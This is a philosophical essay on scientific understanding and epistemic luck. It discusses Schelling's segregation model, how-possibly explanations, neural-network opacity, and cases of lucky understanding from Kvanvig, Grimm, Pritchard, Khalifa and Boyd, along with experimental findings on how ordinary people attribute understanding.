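If V is 4 and C is 10, a lone hawk among doves gets 4 where a dove gets 2, so hawks spread. Among hawks, a lone dove gets 0 where a hawk loses 3, so doves spread. The two types balance when the share of hawks is V/C, or 40 per cent, where each averages 1.2. Doves survive even though no animal holds back for the good of the species.

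No real species consists of pure hawks and pure doves that meet at random. Rohwer and Rice conclude that biologists use the hawk-dove game to study a hypothetical pattern, and learn from it that natural selection acting on individuals *could* produce restraint. Schelling's board does the same for segregation. Both models are mainly useful for answering someone who says that restraint or segregation *must* have come about in some other way.

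*Is credibility a guide to possibility?* treats both the Hawk-Dove game and Schelling's model as autonomous toy models, with no confirmed theory behind them. The two don't seem quite equal, because the game relies on the rule that types with more offspring become more common, which biologists have confirmed many times, while Schelling's rule about when people move has nothing like that support. The title's question is also a good one to put to Sugden, because a story can seem credible and still describe something that could not happen.

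Le Bihan has a more general account that makes sense of these examples. She thinks that part of understanding a phenomenon is knowing which possible arrangements could produce it and how they are related. On this view, someone who can explain how segregation might arise from mild preferences, from zoning and from differences in income understands it better than someone who has only one of these explanations.

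This is plausible for objectual understanding, where the subject is segregation in general, including in cafeterias and churches, but much less plausible for understanding-why. A historian who has read Baltimore's housing laws and its lenders' records understands why the city became segregated, even if she has never heard of Schelling. A reader who knows only Schelling's model doesn't understand why Baltimore became segregated, however well she knows the model.

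Philippe Verreault-Julien takes a how-possibly explanation to be the claim that, possibly, one thing happens *because of* another. On this account, Schelling's model has to support the claim that mild preferences could bring about segregation. It isn't enough to show that people could have mild preferences or that cities could be segregated, which everyone already knew. The support required also depends on the kind of possibility. Moving coins around a board can show that mild preferences could produce segregation on the board, but a claim about what could happen among real households needs evidence about real households.

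### Whether this is understanding of a truth

If Schelling's readers understand something through a model that is false of every city, non-factivists seem to have another example. Sullivan and Khalifa reply that "it is possible that p" can be true when p is false. Baltimore's families could not move for free, but it is possible that people could, and segregation could then result from mild preferences. On their view, everything the reader has learned is a truth about what is possible, and the false assumptions are a convenience, as they said of the gas law.

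How well this reply works depends on which possibility they mean. If they mean that segregation could arise on a board, or in an imaginary world like the board, the reply succeeds, but the reader achieves rather little, because truths of this sort are easy to find. In some imaginary world, for example, Mars influences our love lives, and an astrologer can tell us how. Reutlinger and his co-authors report that de Regt and Dennis Dieks, for much the same reason, dismiss how-possibly understanding as mere intelligibility and put it on a par with astrology.

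Schelling's model deserves a better verdict than that, because many actual people do care who their neighbours are and do move house. Sugden's requirement that a model fit what we know about real causes is useful here, since Schelling's model meets it and the astrologer's account does not.

Sullivan and Khalifa might instead mean that mild preferences could segregate a real city. Most readers think they have learned this from the model. Adding "possibly" to each assumption no longer helps, because if the result depended on moving being free, we could learn nothing from it about places where moving is expensive. The reader must also believe that the features the model gets wrong are not what produce the result. Sugden offers some support for this. He tried different numbers on the board and expects that triangles or hexagons would work as well as squares. But these variations are also models,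 so they are mainly evidence about models rather than cities.

I think factivists can still hold that the reader understands how a real city could become segregated only if the mechanism really would work in one. If it would not, she only has a sense that things fit together. On this view, what she understands need not include any falsehood. But she can't tell from the model alone whether she has understood a possibility for cities or only a fact about the coins in Schelling's model.

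A simple model may still be easier to grasp than a truer one. Reutlinger and his co-authors describe a model of unemployment around Stockholm by the sociologist Peter Hedström, with 87,924 simulated people whose ages, marriages and job histories match official data. They doubt that anyone could grasp it as a whole. With twelve people in a row, one can see exactly who moved and why. Elgin would take this as a reason to prefer the falser model. But a person can use the row to see how the mechanism works and a larger model to check whether it would operate among real people, without believing anything false about either.

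### What people want, and what cities did

Researchers have since put real preferences into models like Schelling's. Sullivan and Khalifa describe work by William Clark, who replaced the single threshold with survey answers, and by Lawrence Bobo and Camille Zubrinsky, who considered racial prejudice as well as a liking for one's own group. These studies support Schelling's idea that preferences for one's own group contribute to segregation, and suggest that they could do so without discriminatory institutions. The studies are much better evidence for the first claim than Schelling's model with coins.

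The surveys fit the second claim less well, because many of the preferences were not mild. In Detroit in 1976, Reynolds Farley and his colleagues found that most black respondents favoured an even mix, but nearly three quarters of white respondents said they would not want to move into a neighbourhood where a third of the households were black. Preferences that strong can produce segregation without any subtle mechanism. Schelling notes that if whites insist on being at least three quarters of a neighbourhood and blacks on being at least a third, no mixture can satisfy both, because the shares add up to more than the whole. So preferences may well have mattered in Detroit, but it doesn't follow that mild ones would have been enough.

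Surveys also can't establish the third claim. They record what people say they want, often after decades of living apart, and someone who grew up in a segregated city may want what she is used to. To find out how much preferences contributed to segregation in Baltimore, researchers would need to know who moved, when, and what else influenced their moves.

Sullivan and Khalifa ask us to suppose that the evidence had instead shown that all actual segregation came from racist institutions or prejudice. They say we would then have no reason to think that Schelling had found any actual cause. That is right, but such evidence wouldn't refute the claim that segregation *could* arise from mild preferences. It would only make that possibility much less interesting to anyone who wanted to understand cities.

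### Transparent models and opaque ones

In a later paper, Emily Sullivan develops the point about evidence by comparing Schelling's model with deep neural networks. These are programs that learn from many examples to sort images or records, and even the people who build them can't follow in detail how they reach their answers. Sullivan argues that the main limit on understanding is *link uncertainty*, a lack of evidence connecting a model to the thing it is supposed to be about, rather than the difficulty of following how the model works. For example, someone can run Schelling's model on a computer without knowing how the program carries out each step and still understand segregation just as well.

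She contrasts two networks. One sorts photographs of skin into cancerous and harmless. Doctors have plenty of evidence that the look of a mole is connected with cancer, so the link between the network and the disease is strong. The other predicts people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. Its makers took its success to support a theory about hormones before birth, but it might have been responding to grooming or to the angle of the camera. The networks are about equally opaque, but only for the first is there much evidence about what its success means. Schelling's model is transparent, but without evidence about a particular city its link to that city is weak too.

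Sullivan is right that transparency can't make up for missing evidence. Someone who understands every move in Schelling's model is no closer to knowing what happened in Baltimore. But strong evidence linking a model to the world doesn't seem to make up for opacity either. A doctor with an excellent network knows that something in the photograph indicates cancer, but not what it is or why it does. Schelling's reader can say why a separated row stays separated, and what would happen if people wanted a quarter of their neighbors to be like them instead of half. If good evidence showed that families in some city had moved for Schelling's reasons, she could use it at once to explain what happened there, while the doctor would still have to find out what the network was responding to.

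## A true history from an unreliable book: understanding acquired by luck

Someone who knows only Schelling's model can explain how a city might become segregated, but she has no evidence that any city became segregated that way. In his 2003 book, Kvanvig describes a person who seems better placed because her explanation is correct and she can use it well. However, she is right only by luck.

Suppose a woman has read a history of the Comanche, who dominated the southern plains of North America in the eighteenth century. All her beliefs about how they did it are true, and she can answer any question about it without guessing, because she remembers what she read. But most history books on the subject are wrong, and she had no reason to prefer the one she picked up. She could easily have picked up another and believed a false story. Kvanvig thinks she understands why the Comanche dominated the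 plains but does not know why, because her beliefs are true by accident.

Kvanvig doesn't say how the book came to be accurate. A careful historian may have written it, in which case the reader was lucky only in choosing it, and Pritchard thinks understanding is compatible with that kind of luck. Or a careless author may have written it and happened to be right. That case is harder for Kvanvig, because the reader's beliefs about the Comanche are then true only by chance.

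### Why Kvanvig says she understands

On Kvanvig's account, as DePaul and Grimm (2007) summarise it in *Review Essay on Jonathan Kvanvig's The Value of Knowledge*, understanding consists of true beliefs whose connections the person sees. To understand why something is so, you have to see how your belief that it is so coheres with your other beliefs. The connection has to be real, but it can be logical, probabilistic or of some other kind.

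Historians give horses a large part in the Comanche story. The Comanche acquired horses that came from Spanish New Mexico, and on horseback they could hunt bison, trade and raid over much greater distances. A reader who believes this, and sees how the horses led to the raids and the raids to power over their neighbours, meets Kvanvig's conditions for understanding, wherever she got her beliefs. Kvanvig says that we look for a more than accidental connection between her mind and the world when we ask whether she knows something, but that once we have settled that her beliefs are true, we judge her understanding only by how she fits them together.

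He adds that we might call the reader lucky to understand what she does, but should not call her lucky to know it, because knowledge rules out this kind of luck. That we might call her lucky to understand is weak evidence that understanding tolerates the luck in Gettier's cases, because people can be lucky to get good evidence without being right by luck. For example, a commuter who happens to overhear that her train isn't running is lucky to know it, but she does know it.

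Kvanvig also uses Richard Foley's example in which lightning strikes a swamp and by chance rearranges particles into a man with true beliefs about almost everything. Foley thinks this Swampman would know a great deal, although he has never learned anything. Kvanvig agrees that there is something "epistemologically extraordinary" about him, but says Swampman has understanding without knowledge.

Kvanvig has a further reason to want understanding to be immune to luck. In his book he asks why knowledge is worth more than a belief that is merely true. He argues that it can't be because knowledge comes from a reliable source, since a good cup of espresso is no better for coming out of a reliable machine, a comparison he takes from Linda Zagzebski. He grants that it is good to have reasons for a true belief, or to reach it in an intellectually virtuous way. But after Gettier, philosophers need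 another condition for knowledge, to exclude luck. The more counterexamples they exclude, the more complicated and arbitrary the condition becomes, and the harder it is to see why anyone should want to satisfy it. Kvanvig thinks understanding needs no such condition, so every part of it is worth having.

### Grimm's hallucination, chestnut and invented books

Grimm agrees that understanding requires truth, which is why his self-proclaimed psychic does not understand the stranger's fall. He uses his other examples to test whether seeing a connection is enough for understanding when the explanation is true by accident.

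In one of Grimm's cases, the CIA slips a drug into Albert's coffee. He hallucinates his dog bumping into a table and knocking a vase to the floor, just as his dog really does this. Albert has a true belief about what happened and sees why it would make a vase fall. But the drug could as easily have shown him a cat or a Frisbee, and Grimm thinks he doesn't understand why the vase fell. Grimm has a second version without the drug, in case anyone doubts that a hallucination can give Albert beliefs about his real dog. In this version a roommate, Stan, wrongly thinks he broke the vase the night before. To avoid the blame, he makes up a story about the dog, which turns out to be exactly right.

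In the next example, a blacksmith likes to put chestnuts on a hot anvil and swing his hammer so that it grazes each one just as it explodes from the heat. Becky comes in on the one occasion when he has forgotten to heat the anvil. She sees the hammer hit a chestnut and concludes that the blow shattered it. She is right, but on any other visit she would have drawn the same conclusion and been wrong. Grimm says it is natural to think that if she would be wrong 99 times out of 100, she does not understand why the chestnut shattered the one time she is right.

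Grimm then supposes that the Comanche book's author bases an explanation on terrible research. In his made-up example, the author claims that the Comanche had a barter economy, that barter makes people competitive and cunning, and that such people win battles. The author has looked at only one society before deciding what barter does to people, but happens to be right. Grimm says that the author does not understand why the Comanche dominated the plains, and that it is very hard to see how a reader of the book could. If they could, it would be hard to see why we need historians and economists, with their elaborate methods for testing explanations.

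Grimm thinks the author's methods would matter even if the book contained only facts and left the reader to explain them. He imagines that the author did no research and invented every fact, like Jayson Blair, a *New York Times* reporter who fabricated stories, but that by coincidence they are all true. A clever reader puts the facts together and arrives at the correct explanation. Grimm grants that she has achieved something, but not that she understands why the Comanche dominated the plains, because her connection to them is too accidental.

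In a final variant, the book has no author because lightning turned swamp muck into an exact copy of a good history book. Grimm thinks its readers might understand the logic of the story, or how things would go for some possible tribe, but not the actual Comanche.

Suppose the Comanche had had few horses and had drawn their power from an alliance. A careful historian would probably have found this out and written a different book. The inventor would have written the same book, and his reader would have explained Comanche power by their horses with the same skill and confidence. Her explanation matches the facts, but it would not have changed if the facts had been different.

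### Lucky facts and lucky links

Grimm's examples involve luck about different things. An explanation includes beliefs about what happened and a belief that one thing happened because of another, and a person can be right about either by luck.

| Example | Beliefs about what happened | Belief about why it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Albert's hallucination | Lucky | Lucky, because he relies on the hallucinated events |
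| Stan's lie | Lucky about the dog, not about the vase | Lucky, because Albert relies on the story about the dog |
| Becky's chestnut | Not lucky | Lucky |
| Author with one sample | Need not be lucky | Lucky |
| Author who invents facts | Lucky | The reader's own inference from lucky facts |
| Book made by lightning | Lucky | Lucky, if the book offers explanations |

Becky's case is awkward for Kvanvig because he thinks understanding consists in seeing connections, and she is lucky about the connection itself. She sees the hammer land and the chestnut break, but she is lucky that this time the first caused the second.

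Belkoniene (2022), in *Reassessing Lucky Understanding*, replies that Becky does understand why this chestnut shattered but can't tell which other chestnuts are like it. Her answers about this one support the reply. Asked whether it would have shattered without the blow, she will say no, and she will be right, since the anvil was cold. Her mistakes would be about other chestnuts, the ones the blacksmith usually cooks. Grimm's example therefore seems less decisive than his invented history, where the reader is lucky about the people she is trying to understand.

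The reader of the invented facts, on the other hand, needs no luck to see the link, because she knows from ordinary experience that riders cover more ground than people on foot. She can work out that a tribe with large herds would have had a great advantage over neighbours without them. This is a how-possibly explanation, like the one Schelling's readers get from his checkerboard. She is lucky that the Comanche were such a tribe. Kvanvig and Grimm disagree about whether a how-possibly explanation that fits the facts by luck amounts to understanding what actually happened.

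### An invented football match

DePaul and Grimm put the objection in a simpler form. You follow the football World Cup through a reporter who makes up all his reports, though you have no reason to suspect him. He writes that the United States beat Italy 2–1 and that the Americans scored the winning goal because the Italian goalkeeper slipped in the mud. By chance, this is what happened. You believe him, and you see how a slip in the mud would lead to a goal.

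You don't know that the Americans scored the winning goal, and DePaul and Grimm think you don't understand why they scored it either. If the reporter had written that Italy scored in the same way, you would have followed that explanation just as easily. They conclude that understanding requires a true explanation, a person who sees how it works, and a non-accidental connection between that person's grasp and the facts.

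DePaul and Grimm say that a more complicated story would not change the basic point, though one might object that this reader has hardly done anything, while Kvanvig's can answer every question about the Comanche. They seem right, since a long report by the same reporter would only contain more lucky guesses. The reader would have more details to connect with one another, but none of them would be based on the match.

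If they are right, Kvanvig's account of understanding needs an anti-luck condition as complicated as the one for knowledge, and understanding loses the special value he claimed for it. DePaul and Grimm suggest that this might instead be a reason to doubt his argument about value. He assumes that if something is good, it should still look good once we have analysed it correctly. But a correct analysis may use unfamiliar concepts, so people may not recognise it as describing something they value. G. E. Moore made a similar assumption when he argued that no naturalistic definition of "good" could be right, because one could always sensibly ask whether something that fit the definition was good. Most philosophers now reject his argument. So Kvanvig could accept that luck destroys understanding and still think understanding is especially worth having.

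### Luck in the information, skill in the connections

In *A Defense of Lucky Understanding* (2012), Kevin Morris argues against Grimm and Pritchard that understanding can be lucky. He separates the luck in a person's information from her skill in connecting it. Belkoniene notes that Morris also gives several reasons to think people can come to understand something from a speaker who does not understand it. Grimm finds this hard to believe of the shoddy historian and his reader.

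The distinction has some appeal. Suppose two people read the book of invented facts. One memorises it. The other works out why the Comanche prevailed, and can say what would probably have happened if their neighbours had acquired as many horses. The second reader's reasoning is her own rather than a result of the author's luck, and "understanding" is the obvious word for what she has achieved.

But she could have shown the same skill with false information. Suppose a woman is paying for a lunch she did not attend. The waiter has lost the order, so he makes up a bill, and by chance he lists exactly what her staff ate, at £18, £22 and £24. She adds up the prices and gets £64. She understands why dishes at those prices come to £64, but she would have understood the sum on a wrong bill equally well. If the bill had been wrong, Kvanvig himself would deny that she understood why the lunch cost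 what it did. So understanding the cost takes a true bill as well as arithmetic, and her bill is true only by chance.

This need not trouble Morris and Kvanvig. A gardener's skill and lucky weather can together produce a good garden, and the luck doesn't make the garden any less good. Perhaps understanding can also owe something to chance. The comparison with knowledge weakens this analogy, though, because true belief and good reasoning can also come together by chance, and almost all epistemologists deny that the result is then knowledge. Kvanvig and Morris have to explain why understanding is more like the garden than like knowledge. Kvanvig argues that understanding depends on what one makes of one's true beliefs, but Grimm disputes this.

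Khalifa (2013), in *Understanding, Grasping and Luck*, proposes a stricter test of skill. He argues that understanding why something is so requires believing a correct explanation through reliable abilities, including the ability to tell correct explanations from incorrect ones. An investigator does this by asking what evidence she should expect if each explanation were correct, then ruling out those that don't fit what she finds. The Comanche reader has not shown this ability. She can trace the connections in the story she read, but she would have accepted a false story from another book.

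Khalifa's test would leave many people with very little understanding of history, since most readers never compare a historian's explanation with its rivals. He allows for this by setting a lower standard for students and laypeople than for scientists. He also grants that someone with little ability to evaluate explanations may have some understanding, but he calls such lucky understanding "second-rate". His argument doesn't target Morris, who accepts more luck than Pritchard does. Khalifa acknowledges that philosophers who think understanding is compatible with both kinds of luck do not share his premise about reliable abilities.

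### A collaborator who is right by luck

Rohwer (2014), in *Lucky understanding without knowledge*, notices that in both Grimm's and DePaul's examples, all the information that makes up the person's understanding comes from a bad source. He suspects that this is why readers are so unwilling to say that the person understands. Scientists often reach an understanding by collaborating, so he constructs a case in which the bad source supplies only part of the information.

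A simple example with this structure would be an ecologist who wants to explain why the fish in a lake died. Five colleagues each give her one finding:

1. Farmers spread fertiliser near the lake in spring.
2. Rain washed much of it into the water.
3. Algae grew thickly in early summer.
4. The algae died and rotted in August.
5. Oxygen in the water then fell too low for fish.

She combines these findings into a correct explanation. Four colleagues did careful work, but the one who reported the third finding never visited the lake and made up a result that happened to be right.

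To know the whole explanation, she would have to know each part of it, and she doesn't know that algae grew thickly in early summer. Yet it seems harsh to say that she doesn't understand why the fish died. If she does understand, she does so without knowing the explanation her understanding depends on. Rohwer concludes from his own example that understanding is not a kind of knowledge.

This is a better case for lucky understanding than a book of inventions, but much depends on which finding the colleague made up. The ecologist could have inferred from the fourth finding that there had been a lot of algae, so the invention hardly matters here. If the colleague had made up the oxygen measurements, the ecologist would have no good reason to think that the fish suffocated rather than, say, died of a disease. Her claim to understand would look nearly as weak as the football fan's.

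Grimm could also accept that she understands without giving up his position. Understanding comes in degrees, and she knows four fifths of the explanation. He could say that she understands as much as she knows, and that people round this up to "she understands why the fish died". Rohwer's case would then refute the view that understanding requires knowing *every* part of an explanation, but not the view that understanding consists of knowledge. Refuting the second view would require a case in which adding a lucky truth to what someone knows improves her understanding. The ecologist with the invented oxygen measurements is probably such a case, since she can now predict that pumping air into the lake would have saved the fish. But an ecologist who only guessed that oxygen was low could make the same prediction, and few would say that a correct guess had improved her understanding.

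### Half of the story

Khalifa later proposed a stricter definition of intervening luck about explanations, which Belkoniene discusses. In Chisholm's field, the driver believes something true because of a fact other than the one that makes it true. Similarly, a person has this kind of luck about an explanation if she correctly believes that one thing explains an event, but believes it because *another* thing also explains the event, and she could easily have been wrong.

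For example, a gardener finds her tomato plants dead, with blackened leaves. She takes the blackening for frost damage, but weedkiller drifting over from next door caused it. A light frost did also help to kill the plants, so she is right that frost explains their death. If the night had been slightly milder, though, she would have believed the same thing and been wrong.

Belkoniene thinks the gardener only partly understands why the plants died, because she has missed the weedkiller. On this account, intervening luck always comes with incomplete understanding, but the missing part of the explanation, rather than the luck, makes it incomplete.

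That is a good account of the gardener, but it doesn't help with Albert or the football fan. The dog's bump explains why the vase fell as fully as anyone in the story cares about, and there is no second explanation for Albert to miss. If he lacks understanding, it can't be because his explanation is incomplete.

Belkoniene follows Khalifa in setting aside a similar case of Pritchard's, in which an impostor happens to give the right explanation of a fire. They regard this as luck about which testimony a person comes across, which is usually harmless. It was harmless for the commuter who overheard the news about her train, but she overheard someone who knew. The invented report was never evidence about the match, so the reader's luck seems much closer to the driver's than to the commuter's.

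### What people say about the cases

Kvanvig and Grimm both support their positions by appealing to what seems true of their examples, but they disagree about what seems true. Wilkenfeld, Plunkett and Lombrozo, in *Folk Attributions of Understanding*, presented the examples to people recruited online in the United States. Participants read a story and then rated their agreement, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), with statements that the character knows or understands something.

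In the first experiment, each participant read one of four versions of Becky's story. In one, the hammer blow shatters the chestnut, as it usually does in that shop. In another, the blow shatters it on this occasion only, as in Grimm's example. In the third, Becky has accidentally eaten a hallucinogenic plant, and her hallucination happens to match what the blacksmith does. In the last, the heat causes the explosion and she is wrong. Each participant rated only one statement, either that Becky knows why the chestnut exploded or that she understands why.

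In the second experiment, each participant rated both statements about one of the two lucky versions, in case people notice a difference only when they compare the words directly. The third used Foley's Swampman, who can explain the orbit of Mercury, and an ordinary man who learned the same things. The fourth used Kvanvig's reader, Rebecca, who reaches for an inaccurate history of the Comanche but settles for the only accurate one when someone else takes her first choice. In the fifth, the author of her book hallucinated everything in it, and it is all true by chance. In the last two experiments, each participant rated four statements: that Rebecca knows *why* the Comanche dominated the plains, that she understands why, that she knows the *history* of their dominance, and that she understands this history.

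| Experiment | People counted (excluded) | Effect of luck on ratings | Knowledge compared with understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Becky, one statement each | 154 (133) | None for the lucky hammer blow; hallucination brought ratings down to about the middle of the scale | No significant difference |
| Becky, both statements | 46 (40) | Hallucination rated much lower than the lucky blow | No significant difference |
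| Swampman | 80 (24) | Slightly lower than for the ordinary man | No significant difference |
| Rebecca's lucky choice | 82 (25) | None | Knowledge rated higher, with or without luck |
| Hallucinating author | 98 (28) | Lower for three statements, but not significantly for "knows the history" | Knowledge rated higher |

Wilkenfeld and colleagues report few average ratings, but they do give them for a variant of the second experiment that asked whether Becky knows or understands *that* the chestnut exploded because of the blow. The averages for knowing and understanding were 6.62 and 6.50 with the lucky blow, and 4.22 and 4.33 with the hallucination.

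Participants in the experiments never shared Kvanvig's view that luck takes away knowledge but leaves understanding. In his own example, they thought that Rebecca both knew and understood. The example doesn't separate the two for ordinary people because, unlike most philosophers, they don't see a problem with her knowledge. The case of the hallucinating author is closest to Grimm's invented book, and there the ratings for knowing why and understanding why both fell, as Grimm would expect.

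But participants did not clearly share Grimm's view that such a reader doesn't understand. In another version of that experiment, Wilkenfeld and colleagues asked 107 people whether Rebecca "really" knew or understood, or only thought she did. When the author had hallucinated, the answers split about evenly. Participants gave Becky very low ratings when her explanation was false, so they were much surer that understanding requires truth than that it excludes luck.

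The results have limits that Wilkenfeld and colleagues partly acknowledge. Their samples were small, and an important part of their conclusion relies on not finding a difference. In the first experiment, about 19 people rated each statement for each story. With groups of that size, researchers can expect to detect only large differences, of about nine tenths of a standard deviation. If ratings typically vary by a point and a half, that is more than a full point on the scale. The second experiment was more sensitive because the same people rated both statements, and its averages were very close. The researchers also excluded 250 of the 710 participants, nearly all for failing questions about the stories. Including those who failed did not change the pattern in the first four experiments, but some results of the fifth were no longer statistically significant.

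Psychologists also disagree about how people judge lucky knowledge. Wilkenfeld and colleagues mention a study by Jennifer Nagel and her colleagues that got different results, a second that found differences between cultures, and a third that found differences by age. So results from American volunteers in their thirties may not hold for everyone.

Still, the experiments are evidence against the claim that ordinary people think understanding tolerates more luck than knowledge, and against the claim that they obviously deny understanding to Becky when she sees the lucky blow. That weakens any argument that relies on either claim, but it doesn't show that ordinary people are right. Kvanvig also argues on theoretical grounds that nothing in the nature of understanding requires a condition on where beliefs come from, and Wilkenfeld and colleagues think most existing theories of understanding support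 him. Someone convinced by that argument could accept every result in the table and still recommend that we use "understanding" and "knowledge" differently.

Whether that would be a good idea depends on what we want the words for. Rebecca's answer is as good as an expert's if we only want to find out why the Comanche dominated the plains. But her trust in a writer who hallucinated the contents of his book matters a great deal if we are deciding whom to ask next, about the Apache for instance. Wilkenfeld and colleagues asked participants what Rebecca knows and understands, but not whether they would go to her with another question. They say researchers should study that next.

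## The real fire officer among impostors: luck in one's surroundings

Rebecca was lucky in her choice of book about the Comanche. In *Knowledge, Understanding and Epistemic Value*, Pritchard (2009) holds that this kind of luck, which is environmental, prevents knowledge but not understanding.

In his best-known example, a man comes home to find his house in flames and asks a fire officer what caused it. She correctly tells him that it was a faulty breaker box. She is a real officer, but most of the people around her in the same uniform are on their way to a costume party. The man could easily have asked one of them, who would have made up a cause without admitting to being in costume. Khalifa calls the man Nero, and later philosophers have kept the name.

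Pritchard models the case on one that Alvin Goldman published in 1976 and credited to Carl Ginet. Henry is driving through the country, sees a barn and believes it is a barn. He does not know that the district is full of barn façades, which look just like barns from the road, and that this is the only real barn. Most epistemologists say that Henry does not know he is looking at a barn. Henry sees a real barn, and only his surroundings are deceptive, whereas the driver in Chisholm's field was looking at a dog and never saw the sheep.

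Pritchard thinks Nero, like Henry, does not know. But Nero has all the true beliefs he needs, and he got them properly, from someone who knew the cause. So Pritchard says Nero understands why his house burned down. Pritchard says Nero would neither know nor understand this if he had asked a partygoer who made up the story about the breaker box and happened to be right.

On this view, Kvanvig's reader understands why the Comanche dominated the plains if a careful historian wrote her book, but not if the book is true by accident. Pritchard can therefore accept Grimm's claim about invented history books and still deny that understanding is a kind of knowledge.

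### Why an achievement can survive dangerous surroundings

Pritchard's reason is that understanding is an achievement, meaning a success due to one's own ability. In his example, an archer's arrow hits the target only because one gust of wind blew it off course and another blew it back. The hit is not her achievement. Now suppose she hits the target cleanly, but every other target on the range has a hidden force field that would have stopped the arrow. She could easily have failed, but the hit is still her achievement.

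Henry's true belief about the barn is an achievement in the same sense, since he owes it to his good eyesight. Pritchard agrees that Henry doesn't know, and so concludes that knowledge requires safety as well as achievement. He thinks understanding is an achievement that doesn't require safety, and that it has a special value because achievements are worth having for their own sake.

But even if understanding is always an achievement, that may not be enough. Pritchard says that being an achievement isn't enough for knowledge, so he needs a separate reason for saying that it is enough for understanding. Whiting, in *Epistemic value and achievement*, also denies that coming to understand something has to be an achievement. When Grimm's coffee drinker knocks the table, she sees at once why her coffee spilled, and few people would congratulate her for it. Pritchard makes the stronger claim that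 understanding-why always involves overcoming a significant obstacle or using a good deal of ability. Carter and Gordon dispute this in *On Pritchard, Objectual Understanding and the Value Problem*. In Nero's case, the fire officer did most of the work of explaining the fire.

Guindon, in *Luck and normative achievements*, uses the comparison with achievements to argue that knowledge doesn't require safety either. In his example, Danny runs into a smoke-filled building to save a dog. The elderly couple next door happen to be out for the day. If they had been at home, she would still have gone for the dog, which would have been wrong, but she deserves credit for what she did. In another example, a man sees that the walls of a gallery are red. The owner had planned to paint them white and light them with red lamps, and gave up only because the shop sold her the wrong paint. The man could easily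 have been wrong about the colour, but Guindon thinks he obviously knows it.

If Nero is like the man in the gallery, he knows why his house burned down, and his case gives no reason to separate understanding from knowledge. Guindon does not draw that conclusion. He points out that Henry really is surrounded by façades, while the trick with the lamps never happened, and he leaves open whether this difference matters. Nero is closer to Henry, because his impostors are really there. But people also disagree about whether Henry knows. Guindon cites a study by Colaço and colleagues in which younger people were more willing than older ones to say that people in Henry's position know.

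### What Nero can do with the answer

How much credit Nero deserves depends on what he can do with the officer's answer. Pritchard agrees that Nero must be able to do something with it. In another of Pritchard's examples, a father tells his young son that faulty wiring burned their house down. The boy knows why it burned down, but he has no idea how wiring could start a fire, so he doesn't understand why it burned down.

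Khalifa thinks that Nero also needs to be able to tell correct explanations from incorrect ones, an ability that the Comanche reader did not show. He argues this from two premises that Pritchard accepts: understanding why something happened involves a true belief about what explains it, and this belief must come from a reliable ability. He proposes that the ability to judge explanations is at least part of what philosophers mean when they say that someone who understands something "grasps" it. Nero's conversation with the officer was probably short, and nothing in the story suggests that he considered any other cause.

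Pritchard might answer that Nero has a different reliable ability, finding a good informant. Khalifa replies by comparing two more house owners, Tommy and Mira. Tommy can tell real fire officers from fake ones but can't judge explanations, so he would believe a real officer's mistaken explanation and reject a partygoer's correct one. Mira can't tell the officers apart, but she recognises the correct explanation of a fire whoever gives it. Khalifa thinks that Mira clearly understands why her house burned down and that it is at best doubtful whether Tommy understands why his did.

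Mira's ability also means that she isn't just lucky to be right. Suppose a partygoer tells her that someone threw a cigar onto a pile of oily rags. She remembers that there were no rags in the house, sees that the worst damage is around the breaker box, and doesn't believe him. Since the impostors wouldn't fool her, she both knows and understands the cause. The boy doesn't understand it at all. This is a problem for Pritchard, because neither of them understands without knowing.

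Pritchard needs someone in between, who can follow a sensible explanation but can't tell whether it is the right one. This owner sees how a faulty breaker box could overheat the wires, and can say that the house would still be standing if someone had replaced the box. But he would have followed the story about the cigar just as easily. Most of us are probably in this position when an expert explains something to us, and we do say that we understand. Khalifa would say that this owner understands a little, but less well than Mira. So they disagree about whether the ability to choose the right explanation is part of understanding or a separate, useful ability.

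### Whether Nero's luck is like Henry's

Khalifa also argues that Nero may know the cause after all. If Henry had looked at a façade, he would have formed the same belief, that he was looking at a barn, and it would have been false. If Nero had asked a partygoer, he would have formed a different belief, for example that an arsonist started the fire. Khalifa concludes that Nero was lucky only in the evidence he came across, and that this kind of luck doesn't prevent knowledge. He compares Nero to a bystander who recognises the outlaw Jesse James when his mask slips during a bank robbery. The bystander would not have seen the face from a slightly different spot, but he still knows who robbed the bank.

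Boyd (2020), in *Environmental Luck and the Structure of Understanding*, notices a problem with such comparisons. The bystander, standing in a different spot, would have had no belief about who the robber was, whereas Nero would have had a false belief about the fire.

It doesn't seem to matter that Nero's false belief would have been a different one. Suppose someone tosses a coin to decide whether 317 is prime, and the coin comes up "yes". Her belief could not have been false, since 317 is necessarily prime. But she doesn't know that 317 is prime, because the toss could easily have led her to believe the opposite. Similarly, asking the nearest person in uniform could easily have led Nero to a false belief. So Pritchard seems to be right that Nero doesn't know, unless Nero can judge explanations as Mira does.

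Khalifa thinks a fairer test would involve someone who is good at judging explanations but still lucky. Fiona, a firefighter, collects all the evidence she can from the remains of Nero's house and correctly concludes that the breaker box caused the fire. She doesn't know that the grounding wire, which carries stray current safely into the earth, shorted at the same moment. The wire didn't cause the fire, but it easily could have. If it had, the evidence would have been the same, and she would still have blamed the breaker box.

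Khalifa thinks Fiona's understanding could be better, because she has not ruled out a rival explanation that could easily have been true. He thinks that someone who fails to do this is not evaluating explanations reliably. A colleague who said "It was either the breaker box or the grounding wire" would be more careful than Fiona. Scientists run controlled experiments largely to rule out rival explanations.

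The weak point is the word "reliably". Khalifa calls people reliable at evaluating explanations only if the beliefs they reach could not easily have been false. That condition is safety, and the dispute is about whether understanding requires it. If reliability instead means getting things right most of the time, Fiona may be very reliable, since she would be wrong only in the rare house where the two faults leave the same traces. Khalifa himself treats Henry's eyesight as a reliable ability, although Henry can't rule out façades.

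### A fire unlike its neighbours

Boyd also thinks that understanding is incompatible with luck in one's surroundings, but he doesn't think Nero's case is a good test. To judge whether someone knows something, we assess a single belief, but to judge whether he understands it, Boyd says, we assess his mental picture of how things are connected. Nero was lucky to have a true belief about the breaker box, but given that belief, he connects the box with the fire in the right way, so Boyd allows that he understands. On Boyd's account, Nero's beliefs are part of the circumstances in which he forms his picture, and a person can be lucky in his circumstances without harm. Peter Unger's example is a man who sees a turtle moments after narrowly escaping assassination. He is lucky to be alive to see it, but he knows that the turtle is there.

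This doesn't quite work for understanding-why. The belief that the breaker box *caused* the fire is already a belief about a connection, and Nero was lucky to get that belief right. With a different informant, he would have connected the fire with a cigar.

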